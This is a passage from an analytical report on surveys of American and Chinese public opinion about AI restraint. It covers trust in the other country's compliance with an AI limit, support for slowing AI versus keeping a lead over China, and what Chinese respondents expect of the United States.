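These figures also suggest that believing China is ahead in AI is separate from believing it would cheat. In Pew's poll, 43 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans said China is ahead, as did 41 percent of women and 31 percent of men. But Democrats were less likely than Republicans, and women less likely than men, to have no trust in China to comply. The polls were two years apart, and women and men differed by only five points on compliance. Still, if the two beliefs were closely linked, we would expect Democrats and women to be the more distrustful groups.

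The 74 percent of American voters who chose "no trust" in China's compliance may include people with a little trust, because the pollsters offered no answer between "somewhat" and "no trust". The Lowy Institute offers Australians such an option when it asks about trust in China's conduct in the world. In 2025, 41 percent had "not very much" trust and 38 percent had none at all. If the American 74 percent split in the same proportions, only about 36 percent of voters would have no trust at all in China's compliance. This is a guess, since the countries and questions differ, but it shows how much the missing option could matter.

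The question also didn't say whether the agreement would include inspections or penalties, or whether the United States would be complying at the time. Most respondents probably pictured a written promise with no enforcement, and those who doubted it could still have much more confidence in a limit that outsiders could check. The pollsters did not ask whether the United States would comply, so there is no American figure to compare with the 74 percent.

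Support for fast AI development also rose during the poll. At the start, 19 percent preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, and 66 percent preferred limits. The pollsters then told respondents that slowing down could make China the world leader in AI, and asked which was the greater risk to Americans' safety. Chinese leadership in AI was the answer for 43 percent, and rapid development at home for 36 percent. After the question about Chinese compliance, the pollsters repeated their first question. Support for fast development had risen 14 points to 33 percent, and support for limits had fallen to 50 percent.

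This looks like evidence that expectations about China matter, and the breakdown by age adds to that impression:

| Generation | No trust that China would comply | For fast development at first | For fast development at the end | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation Z | 30% | 34% | 35% | +1 |
| Millennials | 65% | 25% | 33% | +8 |
| Generation X | 83% | 16% | 36% | +20 |
| Baby boomers and older | 89% | 14% | 30% | +16 |

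The generations that distrusted China most also moved most toward fast development, as one would expect if many respondents based their choice on what they expected China to do. The pattern does not hold for other groups. Among White voters, 80 percent had no trust in China, and support for fast development rose 14 points. Among Black voters, only 57 percent had no trust, yet support rose 13 points. Generation Z also started out much keener on fast development, so it had fewer people left to persuade.

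The survey's design makes it hard to tell what caused the shift. McLaughlin & Associates asked two questions about China between the first answer and the second, one about a Chinese lead and one about Chinese compliance, and either could have caused it. The firm also had no comparison group that answered the same question twice without hearing about China. Some people change their answers whenever they are asked again, and others may take the repeated question as a hint that they should.

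The poll is also old. It was taken in May 2024, when Joe Biden was still president and DeepSeek had not yet released the chatbot that topped the American app stores in January 2025. Americans also had an unusually low opinion of China that year. In August 2024, respondents to a survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, which has tracked American opinion on foreign policy for decades, gave China an average of 26 on a scale from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive), the lowest rating on record. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports that the average had recovered to 39 by July 2026. The 74 percent therefore reflects how American voters judged China's word when opinion of China was near its lowest on record.

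### What other pollsters have asked instead

Pollsters do not seem to have published any newer question about whether China would honor an AI treaty, or whether it would slow down if the United States did. The large polling organizations publish hundreds of questions a year, so one could have gone unnoticed, but the closest questions in recent polls are all about something else.

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI. Respondents first read arguments from both sides, and the case against included the claim that such agreements would slow American progress while adversaries like China developed AI without restrictions. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 55 percent supported shared standards and 26 percent opposed them. The institute didn't ask whether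 supporters doubted this claim about China or believed it and wanted standards anyway. It also presented the standards as something to coordinate with allies, so respondents could answer without imagining China joining.

CISSM (2025), a security studies center at the University of Maryland, found that majorities in both parties support an international treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. This support suggests that people don't expect every country to ignore the treaty. But it can't show how much compliance they expect, since people also support laws against burglary without expecting burglars to obey them.

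The closest thing to an actual probability comes from *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter in the Center for the Governance of AI's report on American attitudes (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019). Zhang and Dafoe gave each respondent three of five AI governance problems at random and asked of each, "how likely is it that the U.S. and China can cooperate?" The average answer ranged from 40 percent for preventing surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties to 48 percent for value alignment, which means making AI systems act in line with human values.

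Those estimates reflect expectations about both governments, since a respondent who expected Washington to refuse to cooperate would also have given a low number. If they measured only expected Chinese restraint, the average American would have been too pessimistic to choose restraint under the two-thirds threshold, and slightly too pessimistic even under a threshold of one half. But an average of 48 percent could also come from a population in which half the people say 75 and the other half say 21, so a large minority, or even half the country, could clear either threshold. Averages in the forties are also far above the "essentially zero" of Dodge and Hochberg.

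More recent answers about Taiwan suggest that many Americans would rather not predict what China will do. In May 2026, YouGov asked whether China might invade Taiwan in the next year. Twenty-eight percent said yes, 19 percent said no and 53 percent were not sure. Asked about the next 20 years, 43 percent were still not sure. In the compliance poll, only 9 percent said they didn't know. Taiwan is a much more familiar subject than AI treaties, so people are unlikely to have had better-informed expectations about the treaty. More likely, people can answer a question about trust from their feelings about China, but notice how little they know when asked what will happen.

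### General distrust of China and expectations about AI

A fair amount of evidence suggests that people's answers about China and AI depend mostly on how they feel about China and have little to do with AI itself. In all 25 countries in its 2025 survey, Pew Research Center found that people with a favorable view of China were more likely to trust it to regulate AI. In Turkey, 55 percent of those who viewed China favorably trusted it to do so, compared with 21 percent of those who did not. The same pattern held for views of the United States and trust in it to regulate AI, and the gap in Turkey was even wider, at 57 percent to 12 percent.

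RAND found that Americans who knew more about AI applications thought American leadership in AI more important, even after RAND adjusted for sex, education and age. But they were no more and no less worried about China leading. RAND concludes that the worry comes from a broader sense of rivalry with China rather than from fears about AI. This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since a person can fear what China would do with AI without knowing much about its applications.

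Americans treat AI as a special case when asked what to share with China. In one YouGov survey, 39 percent thought American companies should share medical research with Chinese companies, but only 10 percent thought they should share AI research. General dislike of China would not explain the American Compass poll, in which voters wanted President Trump to seek a deal for more economic cooperation with China by 66 percent to 12, yet 58 percent would ban all sales of advanced AI chips to it.

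People can have this special caution about AI without expecting China to race. American Compass asked people who would restrict chip sales which argument they found most convincing. Among those who wanted a complete ban, 44 percent chose the danger of AI in the hands of an authoritarian government, and 17 percent chose the need to build the biggest possible lead in a race. Their most common fear was how China would use AI, a danger that a slower pace would delay but not remove.

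In the same poll, 70 percent agreed that the Communist Party controls both China's private companies and its military. People who believe that should also believe that the party could enforce a limit on AI if it chose to, so their doubts about Chinese restraint must be mainly about the party's intentions. *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs, Iran* (Montanaro, 2026) reports that Americans largely see China as an economic rival that seeks global dominance, based on a May 2026 poll by NPR, the Chicago Council and Ipsos. That belief would give people reason to doubt that China would keep a treaty it could break for advantage, but less reason to doubt that it would keep a limit that also protected China.

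General feelings toward China have been changing quickly, which could in principle help to separate them from distrust over an AI agreement. Kafura reports that by July 2026, 57 percent of Americans favored friendly cooperation and engagement with China, while 40 percent wanted to limit the growth of its power. When YouGov (2026) asked about Taiwan, Americans were almost evenly split, with 34 percent preferring a strong stand and 36 percent preferring good relations with China. Three years earlier, they had preferred a strong stand by 51 percent to 24. If distrust over an AI agreement is part of the general feeling, it should have softened as well.

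The limited evidence does not show that Americans' warming toward China had made them trust it more on AI by 2025. An earlier Pew survey, cited by Chivvis and colleagues, found that a third of Americans saw China as an enemy in April 2025, down from 42 percent the year before. But that same spring, 76 percent did not trust China to regulate AI effectively, about the same share as had no trust in its compliance in 2024. The comparison is weak because the two trust questions differ and most of the warming came later. Repeating the 2024 question today would be far more useful.

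Some of the pessimism about China may reflect a broader doubt that anyone will stop. In 2025, 44 percent of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI effectively, and 47 percent did not. That autumn the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that most Americans expected superhuman AI to arrive and did not expect technical obstacles or the government to prevent it. A voter who thinks nobody will stop would not trust China to keep to a limit, and might well not trust the United States to do so either.

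## Whether Americans would accept restraint if China did not

In 2024 most American voters did not trust China at all to keep an agreement to limit AI. How much that distrust makes them want to race should depend on whether they would hold back even if China did not. Pollsters have often asked Americans to weigh safety against speed, and sometimes against the American lead. Safety usually wins by a wide margin, but the margin shrinks when the question makes falling behind sound more dangerous. No pollster seems to have asked what Americans would want if China were certain not to hold back.

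### Choosing between safety and the lead

Swartz bases his claim that voters put safety first on a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters from April 3 to 7, 2026. When forced to choose, a majority wanted stricter rules for AI even if that meant, in Swartz's words, "potentially ceding the lead in AI to China". He doesn't say how large the majority was. More Republicans favored regulation than opposed it. In March 2025, the firm had asked 2,299 voters about a milder consequence of stricter rules, that American companies would become less competitive globally. Majorities across party lines accepted it.

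In a December 2025 Fox News survey of 1,001 registered voters, 8 in 10 favored a careful approach to AI development to manage the risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). As Balara describes the options, they don't imply that a careful country would fall behind, so voters could choose caution and still expect the United States to stay ahead.

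The AI Policy Institute's poll of 1,040 Americans in June 2024 has a similar weakness. TIME reports that 75 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first. But the institute described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so respondents could have chosen it because they feared China. In the same poll, 50 percent preferred using America's lead to restrain every country, while 23 percent preferred outpacing China, but the more popular option didn't require giving up that lead either.

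Support for caution drops below half when the question presents both sides as risks. Napolitan News Service's *39% Say AI is Good for America* (2026) reports a March survey of 1,000 registered voters. Forty-three percent thought the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation, 33 percent thought it was imposing strict regulations that might let countries like China take the lead, and 23 percent were not sure. In the 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, however, more people saw Chinese leadership in AI as the greater risk. Opinion may have changed in two years, but the questions also differed. The newer poll mentioned rules that *might* let China lead, while the older one asked about the danger of a Chinese lead itself.

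Politico polled more than 2,000 adults in September 2026. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the poll's summary, which said that 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but that respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 48 percent agreed in the same poll that AI was already advanced enough to pause its development. So at least 15 percent of respondents saw a real possibility of destruction but did not back a pause. Some of them probably feared falling behind, and others may have thought a pause would not work.

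Other pollsters ask about safety and about China separately, then compare the answers. In an AP-NORC poll described in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. In the Human Artistry Campaign's poll, which Jones reported, guardrails were also more popular than leading China in technology. These rankings show which goal has more supporters, but not how much of one goal someone who holds both would give up for the other.

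Many Americans want both AI safety rules and a lead over other countries. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 80 percent would keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 79 percent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. If the same people answered both questions, at least 59 percent wanted both. Gallup did not ask which they would choose if they could have only one.

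### Questions that leave China out

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls on the pace of AI, none of which mentioned China in the question. Four date from the weeks after Amodei's call for a slowdown. Support for the cautious answer ranged from 55 to 77 percent.

Other pollsters have asked whether Americans would accept slower AI progress, without mentioning a rival. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77 percent wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent would not.

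The table compares these wordings with those that mention China. For the questions about pace, the last column combines people who were content with the current pace and those who wanted a faster one.

| Poll | Cautious answer | Cost mentioned | Cautious | Other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, Sept. 2026 | Companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated" | None | 77% | 19% |
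| Economist/YouGov, Oct. 2026 | AI is "advancing too quickly" | None | 71% | 22% |
| AP-NORC, Sept. 2026 | AI "in the U.S. is developing too fast" | None | 64% | 35% |
| Fox News, Jan. 2026 | The "use" of AI in the United States is moving too quickly | None | 59% | 39% |
| CBS News/YouGov, Sept. 2026 | U.S. companies should stop or slow down | None | 55% | 44% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, Sept. 2026 | Require independent safety standards | Slower development | 86% | 9% |
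| Gallup, 2025 | Keep rules for safety and data security | Slower development | 80% | 9% |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Create AI slowly and get it right | Delayed breakthroughs | 77% | 23% |
| Fox News, Dec. 2025 | Develop AI carefully | Less speed to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules | Possible loss of the lead to China | A majority | Not given |
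| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Limited regulation is the bigger risk | Strict rules might let countries like China lead | 43% | 33% |

### Why support ranges from half to four fifths

The clearest comparison is between the Quinnipiac and CBS polls, which offered American adults the same four basic choices (stop, slow down, keep the current pace, go faster) less than two weeks apart. Quinnipiac found 22 points more support for stopping or slowing down. The most likely reason is Quinnipiac's phrase "until their safety can be evaluated", which gives the slowdown a purpose and an end, and implies that nobody has properly evaluated the systems yet. The difference was largest for stopping, which 30 percent supported in the Quinnipiac poll and 12 percent in the CBS poll. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarizes its result as a wish to slow AI development but not stop it.

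The range also reflects whose AI the question is about. YouGov carried out both the CBS poll and the one for The Economist, but 71 percent told The Economist that AI was advancing too quickly, while 55 percent told CBS that American companies should stop or slow down. The Economist's question covered AI everywhere, including China. AP-NORC asked about AI in the United States and got a figure in between. The results would fall in this order if some people want the whole world to slow down but don't want their own country to go first. The differences could also arise because complaining about the pace is easier than asking companies to change it, or because The Economist's figure is for registered voters while the other two are for all adults.

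In the same Quinnipiac poll, safety standards also had 9 points more support than stopping or slowing down. A question about pace doesn't include the option of regulating AI but otherwise letting it develop, so some people who want rules may choose "slow down" as the closest answer.

The AI Policy Institute found in June 2026 that voters' support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative offered. Sixty-three percent of likely voters supported a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's when the only alternative was no regulation, but 21 percent did when the alternative was mandatory standards. Support for banning local data centers similarly fell from 57 to 38 percent when voters could choose data centers with guardrails. A pollster could therefore accurately report either that most voters want to ban more powerful AI or that few do.

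Naming China doesn't by itself seem to reduce support for caution. In May 2026 Fox News asked about 1,000 voters whether regulation should put protecting the public or promoting innovation first. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that they chose protecting the public by 80 to 19 percent. The split was about the same in the December poll, run by the same two research firms, where the competing goal was staying ahead of countries like China. This is what Swartz's position predicts. But Fox News didn't tell voters in either poll that China would take the lead, and results were closer the more pollsters stressed that danger, as in the Napolitan and Politico polls.

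### Party and age

Democrats usually favor restraint more than Republicans do, but the gap on rules is small. In Gallup's survey, 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans would keep safety rules even if AI development slowed. The AI Policy Institute found that 82 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers seven countries, reports that political ideology did not predict support for regulating AI. In the Napolitan poll, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats (48 to 42 percent) to call light regulation the bigger risk.

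Democrats and Republicans differ more over pace. In the CBS poll, 68 percent of Democrats wanted companies to stop or slow down, compared with 41 percent of Republicans. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI in the United States was developing too fast. In January the gap in the Fox News poll was only 10 points, and in 2024 America's New Majority Project found almost none, with 66 percent of Republicans and 64 percent of Democrats preferring limits on AI development. The polls with large gaps were all taken after President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, citing competition with China. Republicans may have followed him, but the polls' questions differ too much to be sure.

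In the Pew Research Center survey, 54 percent of Republicans put high importance on American leadership in AI, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. But fear of China may not be the main reason the parties disagree about a pause. In the Politico poll, 44 percent of Trump voters and 58 percent of Harris voters would pause AI development. Trump voters were also less likely to see at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity (60 percent against 70), and that difference alone could explain much of the disagreement about pausing.

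The differences by age are harder to explain. In the Fox News poll of December 2025, voters under 30 were more likely to favor caution than those 65 and over. In May 2026 the pattern was reversed, and 66 percent of the youngest voters and 88 percent of the oldest put public protection ahead of innovation. One possible explanation is that older people worry more about both AI and China. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 73 percent of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 percent of those under 35. Pew found that people aged 65 and over were more than twice as likely as those under 30 to attach high importance to American leadership. Older people might therefore choose caution over innovation, but hesitate when the choice is between caution and staying ahead of China.

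That would also fit the 2024 poll, in which baby boomers moved toward fast development after questions about China and Generation Z hardly moved. The AP-NORC poll fits less well, because people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60 even though the question about pace didn't mention China.

### Who would hold back regardless

The polls cannot show exactly how many Americans belong to each of the three types of player, but they give a rough idea. When no rival was mentioned, only 5 percent told Quinnipiac that companies should move faster, and 7 percent told CBS. These respondents are the most likely to want to race whatever China did, though some may already have had China in mind. Those who would keep the current pace are harder to classify, because they may want the lead for its own sake, assume that China is racing, or see little danger in AI.

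People who would restrain regardless are even harder to tell from conditional players. A conditional player with the payoffs in the earlier table needs at least a two-thirds chance of Chinese restraint to choose restraint. Asked whether to have stricter rules even if China might take the lead, this player could take "might" to mean a 20 percent chance that China races. Restraint would then be worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so the player would say yes. If the pollster said that China would certainly race, restraint would be worth 0 and racing 2, so the player would say no. Someone who restrains regardless would say yes both times. Change Research asked only about a potential loss of the lead, so its majority would include both kinds of respondent.

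Some Americans talk as if China's conduct were irrelevant. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press in an interview carried by Fortune that she couldn't see why Chinese competition should prevent Americans from being more humane about AI. But she was objecting to a lack of regulation, and might think differently about a halt that China ignored.

The 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project allows a rough estimate because it asked the same voters about China's compliance and their own preferences. It found that 74 percent had no trust that China would comply, and 50 percent still wanted limits on AI development at the end of the poll, so at least 24 percent must have held both views. These voters are the most likely to accept restraint whatever China does, although "limits" could mean fairly light rules, and having no trust in China is not the same as being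 certain that it will cheat. The voters most likely to make their restraint depend on China's are those behind the 14-point rise in support for fast development after the questions about China. However, the poll had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of them changed their answer because of China.

The same poll allows a crude test of whether people who expect China to cheat are less willing to hold back. Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to have no trust in China, yet at the start of the poll they were just as supportive of limits. By the end, Generation Z and baby boomers differed by 59 points in their distrust of China, but 35 percent of Generation Z and 30 percent of baby boomers wanted fast development. The more distrustful group was not keener to race in either comparison. This is some evidence for Swartz's position, but parties and generations differ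 in many other ways, and comparing individual voters would be a much better test.

Americans who would accept restraint only if other countries did would presumably also want to coordinate with them, since they need some assurance about what those countries will do. When Fox News asked about this in May 2026, 51 percent of voters wanted to coordinate with other countries on regulating AI and 49 percent wanted the United States to act independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination and six in ten Republicans chose independence. But "independently" can mean adopting safety rules without waiting for others, which would suit someone who favors restraint regardless, or refusing to let others have a say in American rules, which would suit someone who wants to race.

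### Whether people believe the stated cost

Respondents in these majorities may choose safety because they don't believe they will have to sacrifice anything for it. Change Research mentioned only a potential loss, and the 36 percent of Americans who told Pew that China is already more advanced in AI may feel that the United States has no lead to lose. Respondents also give up nothing by choosing stricter rules in a survey, whether or not the rules would require sacrifices in practice.

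Still, some people accept that restraint has drawbacks and choose it anyway. In a University of Maryland survey, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) gave respondents arguments for and against regulating AI. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation, but majorities of both parties still supported all five proposals for domestic regulation. The drawback in this case was harm to innovation, and losing to China might have weighed more heavily.

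The 16-point fall in support for limits during the 2024 poll is the best indication of how much a reminder about China can matter. Most supporters did not change their minds, but support dropped from a clear majority to half. If a similar reminder had the same effect today, support would fall from 77 to 61 percent in the Quinnipiac poll and from 55 to 39 percent in the CBS poll. This is only a guess, since people who have just lived through a public debate about slowing down may have already heard the argument about China.

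If Parrack is right that America's advantage in computing power would survive slower research, voters who doubt that a slowdown would lose America its lead are judging the payoffs sensibly, and their belief threshold should be lower. But opponents of a slowdown would try to convince them otherwise, and a president would have to defend restraint after that campaign had begun.

Many voters may not have firm views on AI. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, commissioned for a new organization launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed. Half of the voters said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last on a list of 13 issues they cared about. If a president slowed AI down, most voters might therefore agree, but few might change their vote over it.

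## What people in China expect of the United States

There is even less evidence about what people in China expect of the United States than about what Americans expect of China. Nobody seems to have published a survey in which people in China were asked whether the United States would slow down on AI, whether it would keep an agreement to limit AI, or what it would do if China held back first. A poll published only in Chinese, for example in Global Times, may have gone unnoticed abroad. The surveys available in English show that most Chinese people think the American government wants to hold their country back, but that most still want China to cooperate with it at least some of the time.

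### A threat with common interests

From April 25 to June 16, 2025, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center surveyed 1,002 adults across mainland China about foreign policy by calling random mobile numbers. Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues report in *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* that 17 percent considered the United States a friend of China and 83 percent did not. Respondents rated only Japan about as poorly.

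Few respondents wanted outright confrontation. Asked how China should deal with the United States, 61 percent chose both friendly cooperation and limiting American power, each when appropriate. Another 23 percent chose friendly cooperation alone, and 15 percent wanted China to work actively to limit American power. That last share was 25 percent among people who thought China already had the stronger economy. If fear of American strength were the main reason for wanting to limit it, one would expect this group to choose that answer less often than others.

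Respondents were more divided on what China should do with its own power. Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues report in *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership* that 48 percent wanted China to share leadership of the world with others and 41 percent wanted it to be the dominant leader. Someone who wants dominance might prefer a solo lead in AI to joint restraint, and would then want China to race regardless of what the United States did. But 77 percent said China should be more willing to make decisions within the United Nations, even if this sometimes meant accepting a policy that was not its first choice. At least 18 percent must have wanted both dominance and more decisions within the United Nations, so wanting China to dominate does not rule out accepting some limits.

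The survey had no question about AI. The full questionnaire, NORC's *2025 Chicago Council Survey* (2025), mentions technology only as a topic that might interest people and as a source of China's influence. Its list of eight possible threats did not include AI, though it did include economic competition with the United States, which 55 percent called a major threat. The pollsters also thought that self-censorship had influenced some answers, according to The Star's *What do ordinary Chinese think of US rivalry* (2025).

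The Carter Center and Emory University ran a later, slightly more relevant survey of 2,506 adults from a Chinese company's panel between October 2025 and January 2026. *Threat and Opportunity* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) reports that 73 percent agreed that the United States was a threat to China's national security, up from 61 percent in a smaller trial survey the previous summer. Of those who saw a threat, 83 percent pointed to Taiwan and 80 percent to American influence over international trade and economics.

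Even so, 68 percent said the two countries had a common interest in technological innovation, almost as many as said the same about trade and global security. This is more hopeful than the answers about threats, but people can see a common interest without expecting cooperation, as players can in an assurance game.

### Belief in American containment

The closest thing to a Chinese poll on American intentions is *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2024), from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a think tank at Tsinghua University in Beijing that also advises policymakers. In April, 2,662 adults answered its online questionnaire, where they could agree with as many statements about American strategy as they liked. Almost 88 percent agreed that the United States was trying to contain China's development, 8 percent that it wanted healthy competition, and 6 percent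 that it wanted to cooperate for shared prosperity.

In CISS's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults in July and September 2025, the share who believed the United States wanted to contain China had fallen to 79 percent. About 13 percent now thought it wanted healthy competition, and 15 percent thought it wanted cooperation. The survey's design may explain part of this change. Before answering questions about the United States, three of the four groups of respondents read positive, negative or neutral news reports. The group that read nothing rated the United States at 41 out of 100. Negative reports lowered the rating to 35, but positive and neutral ones raised it to 48 and 50, so the reading probably made respondents friendlier overall.

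Either figure suggests deep suspicion of what the United States wants, but the belief threshold depends on what it would do. Many respondents seem to have distinguished between the two. More than 40 percent of the 2024 sample agreed that the United States did not want war or military competition with China, so at least 28 percent must have believed both this and that it was trying to contain China.

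The belief that the United States wants to contain China could make restraint less attractive to China even if everyone there expected the United States to keep its word. A Chinese official who agrees with the experts in Global Times that even an American slowdown is meant to preserve American dominance may expect the United States to honor a joint limit precisely because the limit would keep China in second place. In the earlier table, this belief would lower R, the payoff when both sides restrain, but would not change q, the chance that the United States restrains. If R falls from 4 to 3.5, the belief threshold rises from 67 to 80 percent. If R falls below 3, the payoff from racing alone, China would do better to race even if it were certain that the United States would restrain.

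The 2025 survey also asked how threatening 17 security challenges were to China. Strategic competition with the United States ranked first. A "technological blockade" against China ranked third, with 44 percent rating it a high or very high threat. Artificial general intelligence or superintelligence getting out of control ranked thirteenth, and 30 percent rated it that highly. A limit on AI that left the present export controls in place would address the worry about losing control of AI, but not the greater worry about other countries withholding technology from China.

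Forty-seven percent of these people were optimistic about relations with the United States over the next five years, and 23 percent were pessimistic. Respondents apparently saw containment as a normal part of the relationship and thought the two governments could still get along better than they had.

### The same questions in both countries

Researchers have asked Chinese and American respondents the same questions in a few surveys. *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* (Smeltz and Dong) compares the telephone survey with the Chicago Council's American polls. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) examines attitudes to military AI in nine countries, including China, Taiwan, Germany and the United States. The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,000 internet users in each country between January and March 2026. The last four rows of the table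 show average answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Question | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with the other country when appropriate, limit its power when appropriate | 61% | 60% |
| Only cooperate | 23% | 18% |
| Only limit its power | 15% | 18% |
| Own country should be the world's dominant leader | 41% | 22% (in 2023) |
| Own country's technology and innovation are very important to its influence | 76% | 62% |
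| Trust in the other country to behave responsibly in the world | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Trust in one's own country to do so | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| Unchecked AI could threaten humanity's existence | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Military uses of AI are appropriate | 5.4 | 4.9 |

Distrust is mutual and about equally strong. Chinese respondents trusted the United States 0.3 points more than Americans trusted China, but this small difference doesn't mean much, because the surveys were in different languages and people in different countries may use the same scale differently. The two groups differed much more in how much they trusted their own country, with Chinese respondents the more trusting. Even if some were reluctant to criticize their government, many probably see China as the responsible side. They could therefore find it hard to understand why Americans would doubt China's restraint, and could fail to see American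 precautions as defensive, which is the central misunderstanding in the security dilemma.

The survey by Jungherr and colleagues also allows a rough test of whether distrust of the rival makes people want more AI weapons. It asked respondents how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analyzing satellite images to a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. If people supported these uses mainly because they feared the other side, those who trusted it least should have supported them most.

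Jungherr and colleagues found no such pattern in either country. Among Chinese respondents, each additional point of trust in the United States was associated with about 0.02 points more support for military AI, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Among Americans, trust in China had no measurable association with support. Across the nine countries, support for military AI was linked mainly to the belief that AI in general is beneficial, and to a lesser extent to hawkish views on the use of force.

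This is the best available evidence on whether Chinese views of the United States affect support for an AI buildup, and it suggests that the effect is small. But the test is indirect, because a person can find a weapon appropriate without wanting to build it as fast as possible, and trust in a country's general conduct doesn't show what someone expects of its AI policy. Another result does fit the idea of an arms race. Across the nine countries, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may assume other countries are already building such systems and that going without them would be dangerous. A simpler explanation they consider is that people who think AI is powerful rate both its risks and its military value highly. They cannot separate the two explanations with their data.

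### Students at two elite universities

Only one survey asked Chinese respondents about AI and the United States in the same question, and it covered only students. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, the two most prestigious universities in China. They recruited participants through each university's Treehole, an online platform open only to current students, and paid them 3 to 20 yuan (up to about $2.80) through WeChat.

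Students said how far they agreed that AI would be developed safely "without cooperation between China and the United States". About 61 percent disagreed, meaning they thought safety required cooperation, while 26 percent agreed and 14 percent were neutral or unsure. Their answers show how dangerous they thought a world without cooperation would be. Students could disagree with the statement whether or not they expected the United States to cooperate. The result still matters because people who see more danger in racing have a lower belief threshold. Corvino and Li caution that disagreeing was also the answer closest to the Chinese government's position.

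Of the same students, 43 percent opposed pausing the development of large AI systems worldwide for at least six months, 35 percent were in favor and 21 percent were neutral or unsure. When YouGov asked Americans a similar question in 2023, about 60 percent were in favor.

The students who opposed the worldwide pause may simply have seen little reason for one. Only 17 percent of students thought AI could eventually threaten the human race, while 64 percent disagreed. Students who see nothing to gain from a joint pause have no reason to support it, whatever they expect the United States to do. Opponents apparently weren't afraid that China would have to stop alone, since the proposed pause would have included the United States. Some may have doubted that American companies would really stop, but Corvino and Li didn't ask about that.

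Despite the opposition to a halt, 85 percent of the students wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI. Corvino and Li cite a similar pattern in an earlier Chinese survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research group. In that survey, 27 percent supported a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and 6 percent supported a pause in all research on large models. But 91 percent supported requiring an ethics, safety and governance framework for large models used in social services. Americans also prefer rules to a halt, though far more of them than Chinese respondents would accept a halt.

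Corvino and Li surveyed students at Tsinghua and Peking universities because many of their graduates will one day influence Chinese policy. The students are a weak stand-in for the officials who influence it now, because they don't see intelligence reports or party directives and nobody holds them responsible if they misjudge the United States. Those who answered were also volunteers from two campuses in one city.

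Students may well be friendlier toward the United States than officials are. In the telephone survey, younger people and those with a college education were somewhat more likely than others to call the United States a friend of China. College graduates also preferred shared leadership to Chinese dominance by 57 to 35 percent, while the public as a whole was much more evenly divided. Surveys of the general public provide little evidence about officials' views because they include so few officials. Fewer than 1 percent of the employed people in the telephone survey were party or government cadres. CISS's 2024 sample was 2.6 percent civil servants, or about 70 people, and its report doesn't give their views of American strategy separately.

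### Enthusiasm for AI is not trust in America

Journalists often cite polls showing that Chinese people trust AI more than Westerners do. Semafor's *China’s trust of AI is higher than the US’* (2025) reported a poll by the public relations firm Edelman, which found that 54 percent of people in China embraced greater use of AI, compared with 17 percent in the United States. Chinese respondents were also more likely to believe that AI could help with climate change, mental health and poverty.

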